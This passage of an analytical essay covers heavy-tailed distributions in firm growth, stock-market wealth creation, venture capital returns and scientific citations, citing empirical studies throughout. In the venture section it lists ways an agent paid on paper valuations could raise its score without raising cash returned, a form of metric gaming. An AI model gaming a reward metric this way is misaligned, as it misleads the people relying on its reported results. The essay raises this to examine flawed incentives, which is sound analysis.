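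Log growth g should be normal for the same reason that log size is. For example, 250 daily shocks with a standard deviation of 1% give yearly log growth a standard deviation of 0.158, close to the 0.155 that Arata reports for Japanese manufacturers in 2003. If log growth were normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.158, about one firm in 170,000 would double its sales in a year.

### Growth rates are not normal

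In 1996, Michael Stanley and co-authors published a study of US manufacturing companies from 1974 to 1993 that contradicted the prediction. Most firms grew or shrank very little, and large changes were much more common than under a normal distribution. Growth rates approximately followed a Laplace distribution, which has density (1/2a) · exp(−|g − m|/a) at growth rate g, where m is the centre, a is the scale, and the standard deviation is a√2. With density on a logarithmic axis, this distribution looks like a tent, while a normal distribution looks like a parabola.

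Pooling different industries could have produced the tent shape, so Bottazzi and Secchi (2005), in *On the Laplace Distribution of Firm Growth Rates*, fitted growth rates separately for 55 Italian manufacturing sectors. They used a family of curves with a shape parameter b, which is 2 for a normal distribution and 1 for a Laplace. Lower values of b mean fatter tails. Nearly 80% of the sectors had a b between 0.85 and 1.2.

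Arata found similar results among more than 100,000 Japanese firms with at least 40 employees. Yearly estimates of b ranged from 0.74 to 0.99 for manufacturers and from 0.60 to 0.81 for other firms. Arata also measured each firm's growth relative to its own average and volatility, which removes one effect of mixing steady firms with erratic ones, and still rejected a normal distribution in all six manufacturing sectors tested.

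A worked example shows how much the shape matters. Suppose log growth is Laplace, centred on zero, with scale 0.25. The chance that it exceeds g is ½ · e^(−4g) for positive g. The growth factor, next year's sales divided by this year's, is G = e^g, so

P(G > y) = ½ · y^(−4) for y above 1.

Log growth here has an exactly exponential tail, so it is light-tailed, but the growth factor has a power-law tail with α = 4. When log growth follows a Laplace distribution with scale a, the growth factor has α = 1/a. The first two rows of the table compare this case with a normal distribution of the same variance.

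| Log growth | Sales double | Sales grow tenfold | Sales grow 150-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 0.354 | 2.5% | 4 in 100 billion | practically never |
| Laplace, scale 0.25 | 3.1% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in a billion |
| Laplace centre with power-law tails | 3.1% | 1 in 310 | 1 in 1,500 |

The two distributions give nearly the same probability that a firm doubles in size, but their probabilities of tenfold growth differ by a factor of more than a million. It is hard to tell them apart by counting doublings in a data set with a few thousand observations.

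The last row comes from a model by Fu, Pammolli and colleagues, in *The Growth of Business Firms*. They treat a firm as a collection of units, such as products. The number of units grows in proportion to how many the firm already has, and the sales of each unit rise or fall by a random percentage. The resulting distribution has a Laplace-like centre, but its density falls as |g|^(−3) farther out. Integrating their main formula gives the chance that log growth exceeds g:

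V / (g + √(g² + 2V))²

The parameter V sets the spread, and the table uses V = 0.068 to match the chance of doubling under the Laplace distribution. For large g the expression approaches V/(4g²), so the density exponent of 3 corresponds to a tail exponent of 2 for log growth. The growth factor itself has a tail heavier than any power law, so its mean would be infinite if the formula held for arbitrarily large growth.

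Fu and colleagues derive the formula for an intermediate range of growth. Beyond that range the formula no longer holds, and a firm's growth follows the growth of its individual units. For their data on drug companies, the range ends at a log growth of about 0.6, just short of a doubling, so the tenfold and 150-fold figures in the last row are extrapolations. However, the model fits the data better than a plain Laplace distribution, both for 189,303 pharmaceutical products sold by 7,184 firms and for listed US companies.

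A companion paper, *A Generalized Preferential Attachment Model for Business Firms Growth Rates*, finds that the firms in those tails are mostly younger and smaller, with one or a few products. Kaldasch (2025), in *The Growth Rate Distribution of Firms*, likewise attributes tails heavier than a Laplace to the mixing of small, volatile firms with large, steady ones. For a drug company of average size, Kaldasch's model gives a Laplace scale of 0.51, which implies an α of about 2 for the growth factor. The scale of about 0.1 for Japanese manufacturers implies an α of about 10. However, Arata discarded changes of more than 0.7 in log sales, roughly a doubling or a halving, so the Japanese figure describes ordinary years and is little evidence about extreme ones.

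Moran and colleagues kept the extremes in their data on 24,233 listed US companies. In about one case in 1,000, sales rose or fell by a factor of more than 150 within a year. This is much closer to the last row of the table than to the Laplace row. But they compared each quarter's sales with those of the same quarter a year earlier, so a company that sold almost nothing in one of the two quarters can show an enormous growth factor without ever becoming large.

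### Jumps or many small steps

If Gibrat's third assumption fails, a few large events may drive growth. Arata keeps the other two assumptions and shows that only one process satisfies them and produces a Laplace distribution. Log sales in this process move entirely by jumps, and jumps of size x arrive at a rate of e^(−|x|/a)/|x| a year. With a = 0.25, a firm has about 1.5 jumps a year larger than 0.095 in either direction (a rise of more than 10% or a fall of more than 9%), and these account for 94% of the variance in its growth.

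If single events matter this much, that would be encouraging for an agent seeking large effects. Arata suggests radical innovations and lumpy investment as possible causes, but cannot identify which is at work. The distribution of growth rates is also roughly symmetric, so the big events include losing a main customer as well as launching a successful product.

The argument depends heavily on growth being independent over time, because yearly sales figures don't show individual jumps. Moran and colleagues find that growth is correlated even over three and four years, and that firms go through persistently good, bad or volatile periods. A run of small shocks in the same direction could therefore produce a very large yearly change without any jump.

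Bottazzi and Secchi offer an explanation without large jumps. In their model, firms compete for business opportunities, each of which has a small effect, and a firm that has won some is more likely to win others. If two opportunities are assigned independently between two firms, a given firm gets none, one or both with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Under the model's rule, each outcome has probability 1/3. With many firms, the number of opportunities per firm varies so much that the sum of their small effects follows a Laplace distribution. Arata objects that the model must erase every firm's advantage at the end of each year, because otherwise one lucky firm would end up with everything.

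Models that build firms from sub-units also have to explain why volatility falls so slowly with firm size. If a firm consisted of equally large, independent units, its volatility would fall with the square root of its size, so a firm 100 times larger would be a tenth as volatile. In the US data, it is about 40% as volatile. Xavier Gabaix, and separately Matthieu Wyart and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, proposed that a few giant units dominate many large firms, so having many units does little to reduce their volatility.

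Moran, Bouchaud and colleagues tested other implications of both models and rejected them. For volatility to decline as slowly as it does with firm size, the models require it to vary widely among firms of the same size, with a tail exponent of about 1.25. The measured exponent is 4.6, which means a much thinner tail. Under the models, the growth of large firms, divided by each firm's own volatility, should also be nearly normally distributed. But the part of the distribution that looks normal covers 95% of observations in the group of smallest firms and only 84% in the group of largest firms. Moran and colleagues suspect that shocks to a large firm's units are correlated because the units share suppliers, customers or a reputation. If so, a decision that affects all the units at once could still noticeably affect a very large company's growth.

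### How few companies create most shareholder wealth

Yearly differences compound over a company's lifetime. In *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets*, Bessembinder (2026) calculates how many more dollars shareholders gained than one-month Treasury bills would have paid them, for each of the 29,081 firms with common stock on the main US exchanges between 1926 and 2025. The total is $91 trillion. Half of it came from 46 firms, and 1,082 firms (3.7%) account for all of it. In 59% of firms, shareholders did worse than they would have with Treasury bills.

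The 3.7% figure is based on gains net of losses. Another 10,802 firms made their shareholders richer, by $10.7 trillion in total, but this only offsets the losses at the remaining 17,197. The 1,082 firms still produced about 90% of the gains before losses are subtracted. Concentration has risen. Between 1926 and 2016, half of the net gain came from 89 firms. The pattern is similar outside the United States. *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?*, from the W. P. Carey School of Business, reports that 2.4% of firms accounted for all net wealth creation worldwide from 1991 to 2020.

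Much of this concentration could arise even if no company had better prospects than any other. Suppose investors put equal sums into many stocks for 30 years, and every stock's yearly log return is an independent normal draw with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.4. The final values are lognormal with σ = 2.2, and the top 3.7% of stocks account for about 66% of the total value. Bessembinder (2018), in *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?*, attributes the skewness of real returns both to compounding and to skewness in monthly returns.

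Most of the stocks with the highest cumulative returns earned them gradually. Over a century, the tobacco company Altria returned 16.5% a year and Vulcan Materials returned 14.0%, which left Altria with almost nine times the cumulative gain. A manager who saw only the final totals might look for one spectacular decision to explain Altria's gain, which came from compounding fairly good returns for 100 years.

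An investor, unlike a manager, can choose among whole companies. But *46 firms accounted for half the wealth generated by the stock market* (Morrow, 2026) quotes Bessembinder, who sharply distinguishes identifying the winners afterwards from identifying them in advance.

### What a manager can cause

None of these figures isolates the effect of a decision, but randomized trials of business support come closer to doing so.

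Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, in *Does Management Matter?* (2013), gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants of large Indian textile companies. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year, and within three years the companies had opened more plants. When the researchers returned in 2017, the treated plants had dropped about half of the new practices but still outperformed the others. In Mexico, Miriam Bruhn, Dean Karlan and Antoinette Schoar (2018) offered a year of consulting to a random subset of 432 small and medium-sized firms. Five years later, the firms offered consulting employed about 50% more people than the rest.

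Cheaper support has smaller effects. David McKenzie's 2021 review of trials of small-business training found average gains in sales and profits of 5 to 10%. Most single trials cannot detect gains that small. A trial needs about 1,500 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5% gain if log sales growth varies between firms with a standard deviation of 0.48, the average volatility in the data of Moran and colleagues.

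An average effect doesn't show whether a few firms account for most of the gain, because nobody observes how each supported firm would have done without support. A trial can still narrow the possibilities. In a Nigerian business-plan competition that McKenzie described in 2017, a lottery among semi-finalists allocated grants averaging almost $50,000. Winning raised the chance of having a firm with ten or more workers by over 20 percentage points. At least a fifth of the winners must therefore have had a firm that size because of the grant, so a handful of very successful firms can't explain the result.

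The effects of small loans are more uneven. Rachael Meager (2022) combined data from randomized trials of microcredit and estimated the effect at each point in the distribution of household business profits. The effect was almost exactly zero from the 5th to the 75th percentile. It was large but very uncertain in the upper tail, especially for households that already had business experience. Meager considers these estimates more reliable than the averages because profits are heavy-tailed. The estimates compare the profit distributions with and without wider access to credit, so they do not prove that the same few households would gain each time.

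Together, the trials show that managers and funders can cause substantial growth, often by ordinary means such as better stock control or more capital. They do not show that the effects of decisions follow a power law, but they do not rule it out either, because a trial with a few hundred firms would probably miss a breakthrough that occurs once in 1,000 attempts.

McKenzie and Dario Sansone (2019) tested whether anyone could have identified the best Nigerian entrants in advance. The judges' scores did not correlate with survival, employment, sales or profits three years later, and machine learning did not noticeably improve on simple models. An agent selecting firms in this setting would achieve little more than the average effect, however heavy the tail.

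### Growth without value

Revenue, headcount and market value are convenient targets, but a company can raise each of them without making anyone better off. Buying a competitor of the same size doubles revenue at once, even if the two businesses produce only what they did before. Selling goods below cost can raise revenue as fast as the company can find money to cover the losses. Inflation also raises revenue unless the figures are adjusted for it, as they are in the work of Moran and colleagues.

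Mergers do not account for the Laplace shape. Bottazzi and Secchi, in other work that Arata cites, treated the firms involved in each merger as a single unit throughout the data, and the distribution was still tent-shaped. An agent optimizing next year's revenue might still choose an acquisition, because it is one of the few decisions that can reliably produce a result far out in the tail.

Headcount rises when a company hires people it doesn't need or puts its contractors on the payroll. In a trial of cash grants, part of an early rise in employment may just be firms spending the grant, so it matters that the Nigerian winners also had higher profits and that researchers surveyed them for years.

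A company can raise its market value without making its existing shareholders richer. If a company worth $10 billion sells $2 billion of new shares and keeps the cash, it is then worth about $12 billion, but those shareholders have gained nothing. Bessembinder's measure avoids this problem because, as LeCompte notes, it accounts for share issues and buybacks as well as dividends. It still depends on the share price on the closing date, so a bubble counts as wealth until it bursts. It also counts only what shareholders receive, so if a company raises its profits by overcharging captive customers or polluting a river, the measure includes the shareholders' gains but not the losses to everyone else.

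## Returns on venture investments

A venture capital fund buys shares in young private companies and hopes to sell them several years later for far more than it paid. Each investment is one draw, and its outcome is the multiple, which is the final value of the stake divided by its cost. An investment that fails completely returns 0x, and one that triples returns 3x.

Startups raise money in rounds, first a seed round and then Series A, B and so on. AngelList, a platform through which groups of investors back startups, has published some of the best-known studies of returns on these investments. Most are by Abe Othman, who was its head of data science. The studies include the unusual claim that returns on seed investments held for long enough have no finite mean, so investors should back every credible deal.

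### The AngelList sample

Othman (2020), in *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, analysed 1,808 investments in companies that had not yet reached Series C. Each investment was at least a year old on 1 June 2019 and had either exited or changed in value. AngelList generally valued unsold stakes at the share price in the company's latest priced round. Without a new round, it kept the stake at cost or marked it down at its own discretion. No outside auditor checked the valuations.

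Othman used the method of Clauset and colleagues to fit a power law to the profitable investments and found a density exponent of about 2.3. The tail exponent α is therefore about 1.3, so the mean is finite. About 1% of the profitable investments had returned 22x or more, and the best had returned over 100x.

The older infinite-mean claim comes from *Startup Growth and Venture Returns* (Othman, 2019) and rests on a theoretical model fitted to AngelList data, not on a direct fit to the returns. The two results can be reconciled, because Othman said in Kauffman Fellows' *Venture Returns With Abe Othman of AngelList* (2019) that the infinite mean emerges only after a little over five years. AngelList's return records go back only to 2013, so few of the 1,808 investments can have been much more than five years old. This also means the direct evidence could not confirm the claim.

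### How growth and time produce an infinite mean

Reaction Wheel's *Power Laws in Venture*, a blog post, gives a simple version of the mathematics. Suppose every startup grows at the same continuous rate g, so that its multiple after T years is e^(gT). Exit times vary, and follow an exponential distribution with a mean of i years. The multiple exceeds x if the startup exits later than ln(x)/g years, so

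P(multiple > x) = e^(−ln(x)/(g·i)) = x^(−1/(g·i)).

Returns then follow a power law with α = 1/(g·i), where g is the continuous annual growth rate and i is the average holding time in years. With growth of 30% a year (g = 0.26) and an average holding time of four years, α is 0.96 and the mean is infinite. Each year the remaining companies gain 30% in value while about 22% of them exit. Since 1.30 × 0.78 is about 1.01, each year adds slightly more to the average than the last, so the average has no finite limit.

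Othman's account allows for slowing growth. A typical startup grows about as much in its third and fourth years combined as in its first. Seed investors hold through the fastest years and have the longest time to compound the gains. If all startups are held for T years and their growth rates are exponentially distributed with mean r, then α is 1/(r·T), so α falls as the holding period lengthens. With r = 0.19, α falls below 1 after 5.3 years.

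The mean is infinite only if some companies keep growing indefinitely. The fund in the first example averages a 3.7x multiple if it sells everything after ten years and 6.8x if it waits 20 years.

Farina, Arpaia and colleagues (2023), of the venture firm Moonfire, raise the same objection in *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction*. They use a power law with α = 1.05, adjusted so that the worst investments return nothing. Under that distribution, the average multiple is about 7.2x if returns are unbounded, 2.5x if no investment can return more than 1,000x, and 1.7x if none can return more than 50x. Almost two thirds of the unbounded average therefore depends on returns above 1,000x. Such returns do happen (the paper cites an estimate of 20,000x for the first investment in Google), but they are too rare for a fund to plan around.

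In the simple model, every company earns exactly 30% a year, and the multiples differ only because some companies exit sooner than others. An investor's multiples would therefore be heavy-tailed even though no company was a better choice than any other. Real startups differ enormously in growth, but in any sample that mixes old and new investments, part of the heavy tail comes from differences in their ages.

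### Does backing everything beat choosing?

If the mean is finite, adding more randomly chosen deals reduces risk but leaves the expected multiple unchanged. If α is below 1, the typical average multiple of n deals grows roughly in proportion to n^(1/α − 1). With α = 0.9, the typical average for 1,000 deals is about 1.7 times that for ten. Othman concludes that any selective investor without perfect foresight will eventually miss a winner large enough to make indexing (backing every deal) the better policy.

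Koh and Othman (2020), in *How Portfolio Size Affects Early-Stage Venture Returns*, examined how returns varied with portfolio size among 10,665 investors on AngelList. The median annual return was 0.0% for investors with up to five companies and 9.1% for those with more. Mean annual returns rose by about 0.07 percentage points with each additional company. Koh and Othman took the rising mean as evidence for α below 1, but acknowledged that better investors might make more investments.

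Koh and Othman averaged annual returns, which could also explain their result without skill or an infinite mean. Suppose one investor backs only a startup that fails, and another backs only a startup that returns 10x after five years. Their annual returns are −100% and 58%, an average of −21%. If both had split their money equally between the two startups, each would have earned 5x, or 38% a year. The average multiple is 5x in both cases, but spreading the money raises the average annual return. Their result therefore does not show that the mean multiple rises with portfolio size.

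In the 2020 study of 1,808 investments, Othman simulated managers who each picked ten at random, and compared them with an index investor who put the same amount into every one. The index beat 66% of the managers before fees and 74% after fees. The managers' investors paid management fees and a share of profits, while the index investor paid AngelList 20% of the profit on each successful deal.

Most portfolios trail the average because they contain none of the rare large winners. This can happen without an infinite mean or even a power law. Suppose that 65% of investments return nothing, 25% return 2x, 6% return 7x and 4% return 20x. The average return is 1.72x. A portfolio of ten random investments has a 66% chance of containing no 20x winner, and without one it rarely reaches the average. The median portfolio returns 1.3x, and 60% of portfolios trail the average.

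Before fees, the random ten-deal portfolios have the same expected return as the index, 1.72x, because the lucky minority earns enough to make up for the rest. An agent therefore has a strong reason to prefer the index if it wants to avoid a bad result, but no reason if it cares only about the expected multiple.

Modest skill reverses the comparison. If a manager doubles the share of 20x winners from 4% to 8%, with correspondingly fewer complete failures, the expected return rises to 2.52x. A ten-deal portfolio then has a 57% chance of including at least one 20x winner, and one such winner is enough to beat the index.

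AngelList has a commercial interest in the advice to invest broadly. Fortune (2014) reported that AngelList took 5% of the profits on each deal in an early version of its group investments. Koh and Othman's paper favourably compares investors in AngelList's own Access Fund, which spreads money across many startups, with other investors on the platform. Othman headed the investment committee of the AngelList Quant Fund, according to The Limited Partner's podcast *AngelList’s Dr. Abe Othman*. AngelList published the 2019 study alongside proposals to let people who do not meet the usual wealth requirements invest broadly in startups.

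Returns also depend on how investors pay for deals. In the example above, a 20% share of the profit on each winner, with no deduction for losers, costs the index 0.27x, while a 20% share of the whole portfolio's profit would cost 0.14x.

### Evidence from other investors

The venture fund Correlation Ventures compiled the returns on more than 21,000 financings from 2004 to 2013. Levine (2014), in *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think*, reports that 65% of them returned less than they cost, 10% returned at least 5x and 4% returned at least 10x. Levine (2019), in *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much*, reports that the pattern had barely changed when Correlation repeated the analysis five years later.

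a16z's *Performance Data and the Babe Ruth Effect in Venture Capital* reports that about 6% of the investments in records going back to 1985 from Horsley Bridge, which invests in venture funds, produced about 60% of the returns. Carta's *What Percent of Series A Startups Become 10x Winners* counts 97 companies whose valuations have risen at least 50-fold since their Series A round, 44 by at least 100-fold, and five by more than 500-fold.

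These figures allow a rough check on the exponent, α. Under a power law, α is the logarithm of the ratio between two counts divided by the logarithm of the ratio between their thresholds. For Horsley Bridge, the table uses the α at which the top 6% of draws from a power law would hold 60% of the total.

| Data | Range or measure | Approximate α |
|---|---|---|
| AngelList, from Othman | Profitable investments | 1.3 |
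| Correlation, from Levine | 1x to 5x | 0.8 |
| Correlation, from Levine | 5x to 10x | 1.3 |
| Horsley Bridge, from a16z | Share of returns from the top 6% | 1.2 |
| Carta | Valuations up 50-fold to 100-fold | 1.1 |
| Carta | Valuations up 100-fold to 500-fold | 1.35 |

All of these values are well below 2, so the tail is very heavy whichever source is right. The evidence for an infinite mean is much weaker. Reaction Wheel's collection of estimates ranges from about 0.7 to 1.3, but it mixes returns with valuations and revenue growth, and many of the figures come from summary charts. In the Correlation and Carta data, α rises at higher multiples, as it would under a lognormal distribution, though Carta's last figure is based on only five companies.

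Othman rejected a lognormal for the AngelList data because it made a return above 100x virtually impossible. Correlation's figures do not justify rejecting it so firmly. A lognormal that matches the shares above 1x and 5x predicts that 4.8% of financings return at least 10x, close to the reported 4%. Its mean is finite, at about 2.5x, and the chance of a 100x return is about 1 in 630. Extending a power law with α = 1.3 from the 10x mark gives 1 in 500. The two differ clearly only at much higher multiples. A 1,000x return occurs once in about 86,000 financings under the lognormal and once in 10,000 under the power law.

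Missing failures distort the average more than the tail. If 30 of every 65 failures are missing from the records in the earlier example, the average rises from 1.72x to 2.46x, but α between any two profitable multiples does not change. *Are "Consensus" Seed Rounds Better?* (Othman, 2025) criticises the data company PitchBook for adding many seed rounds only after a startup becomes prominent. AngelList records financings as they happen, but its sample of 1,808 investments left out companies whose value had never changed.

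Deals made in the same period also tend to succeed or fail together, so buying every deal in a single year does not protect an investor if that year turns out to be a bad one. In Carta's data, 22% of companies that raised a Series A in 2017 are now worth at least ten times as much, while those that raised one in the 2021 boom have been much less likely to reach that multiple. *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers* (Sakamoto, Koyluoglu et al., 2026) accounts for this correlation by modeling each investment as partly dependent on shared influences such as the stock market and the company's industry.

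The boom in artificial intelligence has made the most sought-after deals much more expensive. In *The Hottest Part of Seed Is a Great Way to Lose Money*, Walker (2026) reports that the median valuation among the top 5% of seed rounds rose from $62 million to $174 million in a year. A startup valued at $174 million must reach $17.4 billion to return 100x, even if later share issues don't dilute the investor's stake. A few AI companies could produce most of the gains from this period while the typical investor in expensive AI startups loses money. The cash returns on these seed rounds will not be known for years.

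### Picking winners and getting into their rounds

*Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence against skill. It covers 26,522 startups and 8,249 investors, and compares the investors' real portfolios with ones in which each investment was replaced by a random one from the same year, industry and region. The real portfolios were no more likely than the random ones to achieve high multiples. Even the best investors did no better than would be expected of the best among the same number of random portfolios.

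Knicker and colleagues calculated their multiples by dividing the amount a startup raised in its next round by the amount it raised in the current one, and they counted the result as zero if no new round followed within three years. These multiples are not returns, and a profitable company that needed no more money counts as a failure. All the startups had already attracted venture investors, so the comparison cannot show whether those investors share a skill at rejecting bad companies. Knicker and colleagues also caution that their results do not prove that individual managers lack skill.

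Other research finds that investors' success persists to some degree. Michael Ewens and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf reported in 2015 that which individual investor sat on a startup's board explained 12% of the variation in whether startups went public, and mattered far more than the investor's firm. But investors with good reputations may attract better startups, so their continued success could reflect this access as well as their judgment.

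Heavy tails make skill hard to detect even when it is valuable. In the earlier example, a manager who finds 20x winners twice as often as chance would need over 200 investments, more than many managers ever make, to have an 80% probability of passing a standard significance test.

An investor who can identify the best deals may still be unable to put much money into them. Othman (2025), in *The Truth About Check Sizing*, compared the size of more than 15,000 seed investments with the same manager's median investment that year. Investments less than half the median size had average multiples 1.17 times those of typical ones. Managers told AngelList that the usual reason for a small investment was that competing investors left them no room for more. An index that puts the same amount into every deal may therefore be impossible to buy. An agent without connections will also find that better-connected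 investors have already refused many of the deals open to it.

The advice to back every credible deal also depends on someone being able to tell which deals are credible. In the Kauffman Fellows interview, Othman said that the study had in effect defined credible deals as seed deals on AngelList that later won, a definition investors can't apply in advance. In a later post, Othman added that below some threshold of quality, even the winners no longer come from a distribution with an infinite mean, so broad indexing is no longer justified.

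When the mean return is finite, a drop in the quality of investments can quickly become costly. If the share of complete failures in the earlier example rises from 65% to 80%, and the other outcomes become proportionally less likely, the average return falls from 1.72x to 0.98x. Farina and colleagues find a similar sensitivity in simulations, where raising α from 1.05 to 1.3 makes large random portfolios more likely to lose money than small ones.

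### Paper gains and cash

Most of the AngelList figures include gains that investors have not yet turned into cash. *What Happens to the Typical AngelList SPV Investment?* (Othman, 2023) reports a net return of 26.5% a year for the platform, including unrealized gains. The median single-deal fund takes about three years to break even and then stays near 1x, and the 75th percentile reaches only 2x after about four years. The platform's return therefore depends on a small number of large winners, and on whether investors can eventually sell them at their latest valuations.

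A small transaction can greatly change the paper value of a company. Suppose an agent pays $1 million for 1 million of a startup's 10 million shares. A new investor then buys 100,000 new shares for $1 million, or $10 each, with the right to be repaid first if the company is sold. At the new price, the agent's stake is worth $10 million, or 10x what it paid. If the company is later sold for $5 million, the new investor takes $1 million and the other shareholders divide $4 million. The agent receives $400,000, or 0.4x.

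AngelList discloses that its valuations ignore such rights. An agent paid on those valuations could raise its score in several ways without increasing the cash it eventually returns:

- It could favour startups that are likely to hold another priced round soon. AngelList counts only priced rounds as markups, and Othman finds that companies that have already held one are more likely to hold another.
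- It could encourage its companies to accept a high share price in exchange for terms that favour the new investor, as in the example.
- It could buy more shares in its own companies at a higher price, which would raise the recorded value of the shares it already held.
- It could discourage struggling companies from holding a priced round that would reveal a loss, and leave their shares on the books at cost.

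The error in this metric, the difference between paper value and eventual cash, can be as extreme as the returns themselves, because one small purchase sets the price for every share. Rewarding the agent only for cash returned would remove most of these incentives. But a seed investment may take a decade to pay out, so the agent would have to make many more investments before learning how its first ones did.

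## Impact of scientific papers and patents

Research can take as long as a seed investment to show its value, and most of it never earns money. Universities and funders therefore often judge a paper by its citations, the number of later papers that refer to it. Each paper is one draw, and its citation count is the outcome. Patents offer a second measure that is more closely tied to money.

### How heavy the citation tail is

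The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested in 1965 that the citation counts of highly cited papers follow a power law. *How Popular is Your Paper?* (Redner, 1998) counted the citations that 783,339 papers published in 1981 had received by June 1997. About 47% had none, and 81% had ten or fewer. Only 64 had more than 1,000, and the most cited paper had about 8,900, roughly a thousand times the average of 8.6. On a rank plot, the top 12,000 papers lie close to a straight line, which corresponds to a tail exponent α of about 2.

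That sample mixes fields with very different citation rates. Papers from 1999 averaged 38.7 citations in developmental biology and 5.7 in aerospace engineering. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, took about 75,000 papers in 14 fields and divided each paper's citation count by the average for its field and year. The rescaled counts had nearly the same distribution in every field, a lognormal in which the logarithm of the count has a variance of 1.3. In this distribution, the median paper gets about half its field's average, and the top 1% of papers hold about 12% of all citations.

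Within a field, this lognormal predicts citations well even for the most-cited paper. In the four fields with more than 6,000 papers from 1999, the most-cited paper had 32 to 43 times the field's average, and the lognormal predicts about 40. It is less accurate for Redner's much larger sample, where the most-cited paper had about a thousand times the average. Even after accounting for differences between fields, the lognormal predicts only about 220 times. It also doesn't fit every field, since Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, found that many fields have similar citation distributions but quite a few do not.

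The review *Socio-economic inequalities* (2014) reports general agreement that citations follow a lognormal for most papers and a power law in the tail. The largest tests give less support to the power-law tail. *Power laws in citation distributions* (Brzezinski, 2014) applied the methods of Clauset and colleagues to 2.2 million highly cited articles from 1998 to 2002, counting citations over five years. The tests rejected a power law in 13 of 27 fields, including medicine, mathematics and computer science. In the other 14, the exponent α ranged from 2.24 to 3.69, and the power law usually covered less than 1% of the field's papers. The tests could not distinguish it from a lognormal in any of those 14 fields.

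Brzezinski considers the power law the best model only for physics and astronomy. But in an earlier test of 3.9 million articles from another database, Pedro Albarrán and Javier Ruiz-Castillo accepted a power law in 17 of 22 fields and rejected it in physics.

Much of this disagreement comes from looking at different parts of the tail. Radicchi and colleagues' lognormal has the same slope as a power law with α = 2.3 at ten times the field's average, and α = 4.0 at 100 times the average. Most of Brzezinski's estimates lie between these values, so a lognormal would produce similar estimates.

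The choice between a power law and a lognormal still matters to an agent searching for an extraordinary paper. Both are consistent with about one paper in 200 getting ten times its field's average citations. If the tail beyond that point follows a power law with α = 2.35, Brzezinski's figure for physics, the chance of reaching 100 times the average is about 1 in 47,000. Under the lognormal, it is about 1 in 500,000.

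### Citations attract citations

In 1976 Price proposed that papers gain new citations in proportion to those they already have. Redner's 2005 study of the American Physical Society's journals, *Citation Statistics from 110 Years of Physical Review*, describes a simple way this can happen without authors intending it. An author picks a paper at random, then cites either that paper, with probability 1 − r, or a paper from its reference list, with probability r.

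Suppose there are N papers with m references each, and k of them cite a certain paper. The chance that the next citation goes to that paper is

(1 − r)/N + r · k/(N · m).

The first term is the chance of picking the paper directly. The second is the chance of picking one of the k papers that cite it, multiplied by the chance of then choosing it from that paper's m references. As with the growing groups in the first section, citation counts approach a power law, here with α = 1/r. Redner's earlier figure of about 2 would correspond to r = 0.5.

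In the Physical Review data, papers gain citations at a rate nearly proportional to the number they already have. Even so, *How a "Hit" is Born* (2007) notes that a lognormal distribution fits the 110 years of citation counts better than a power law does.

Misprints suggest that copying is common. If many reference lists repeat the same wrong page number, their authors probably copied it from one another. Mikhail Simkin's *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) cites statistical studies of misprints that put the share of copied citations at about 80%. In the simple model that would make α = 1.25, a much heavier tail than any estimate above, so the model must leave something out. One omission is that almost all papers gradually drop out of use.

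A citation copied from another paper's reference list adds no new judgement of the work. Copying can therefore leave two equally good papers with very different citation counts because one happened to get a few citations early. An agent that studies the most-cited papers to learn what makes research valuable will partly be studying the effects of luck.

### Luck multiplied by ability

Chance alone cannot explain citation counts, because some scientists repeatedly produce highly cited papers. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) tried to separate the scientist's contribution from luck. They followed 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, and measured each paper by its citations in the ten years after publication.

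Sinatra and colleagues found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any other paper they published. It tended to appear in the first 20 years of a career, but the same pattern appeared when the order of each physicist's papers was shuffled, so the number of papers written in each period was enough to explain the timing.

They then tried a model in which every paper by every scientist is a draw from one distribution. It got the timing right but not the differences between people. Their second model gives each scientist i a constant Qᵢ and each paper a random potential p:

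citations = Qᵢ · p, or ln(citations) = ln Qᵢ + ln p.

Both factors, p (luck) and Q, are lognormal. Across the sample, ln p has a variance of 0.93 and ln Q a variance of 0.21, and the two are uncorrelated, so luck accounts for about 82% of the variance in log citations. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) extends the model to other creative work, including films, music and books.

These variances imply that the best of 1,000 scientists, judged by Q, typically gets 4.4 times as many citations per paper as the median scientist, while the best of 1,000 papers by a single scientist typically gets about 23 times as many as that scientist's median paper. Predicting which projects will succeed would therefore be far more valuable than identifying the best scientists, but a scientist's track record helps only with identifying the best scientists. After 20 papers, the standard error of an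 estimate of ln Q is about 0.22, compared with a standard deviation of 0.46 between scientists.

Writing more papers does surprisingly little to raise the impact of an author's best one. Going from 100 papers to 1,000 typically raises the best paper's impact from about 11 times the author's median to 23 times, so ten times the output does roughly as much as doubling Q. If the model held for an AI system that could write thousands of papers, improving the average quality of its work would soon help more than increasing the volume.

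The model doesn't show whether researchers can choose high-impact work in advance. The potential p stands for everything about a paper's impact that the author's identity doesn't predict. Sinatra and colleagues call it luck, but they didn't examine what the projects were about, so an expert who read the proposals might have identified some of the high-impact ones. If scientists became much better at choosing projects with practice, their best papers would tend to come late, but the timing is random. A scientist who chose well from the beginning would have a high Q, so the random timing isn't evidence against that kind of skill.

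*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) reports that a person's best works tend to arrive close together, although the streak can start at any point in a career. The impacts of a person's successive papers are therefore not independent, and an agent that has just produced an unusually good paper has some reason to continue in the same direction.

Researchers also disagree about what Q means. Sinatra and colleagues describe it as ability but acknowledge that the mathematics would be the same if it reflected a scientist's institution, education or subfield. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) repeats this point as one of three reasons not to read Q as ability or quality. Simkin argues in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (2020) that any ability behind a high Q is more likely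 to be skill at marketing. Simkin also thinks an improved version of the copying model could explain the physicists' careers.

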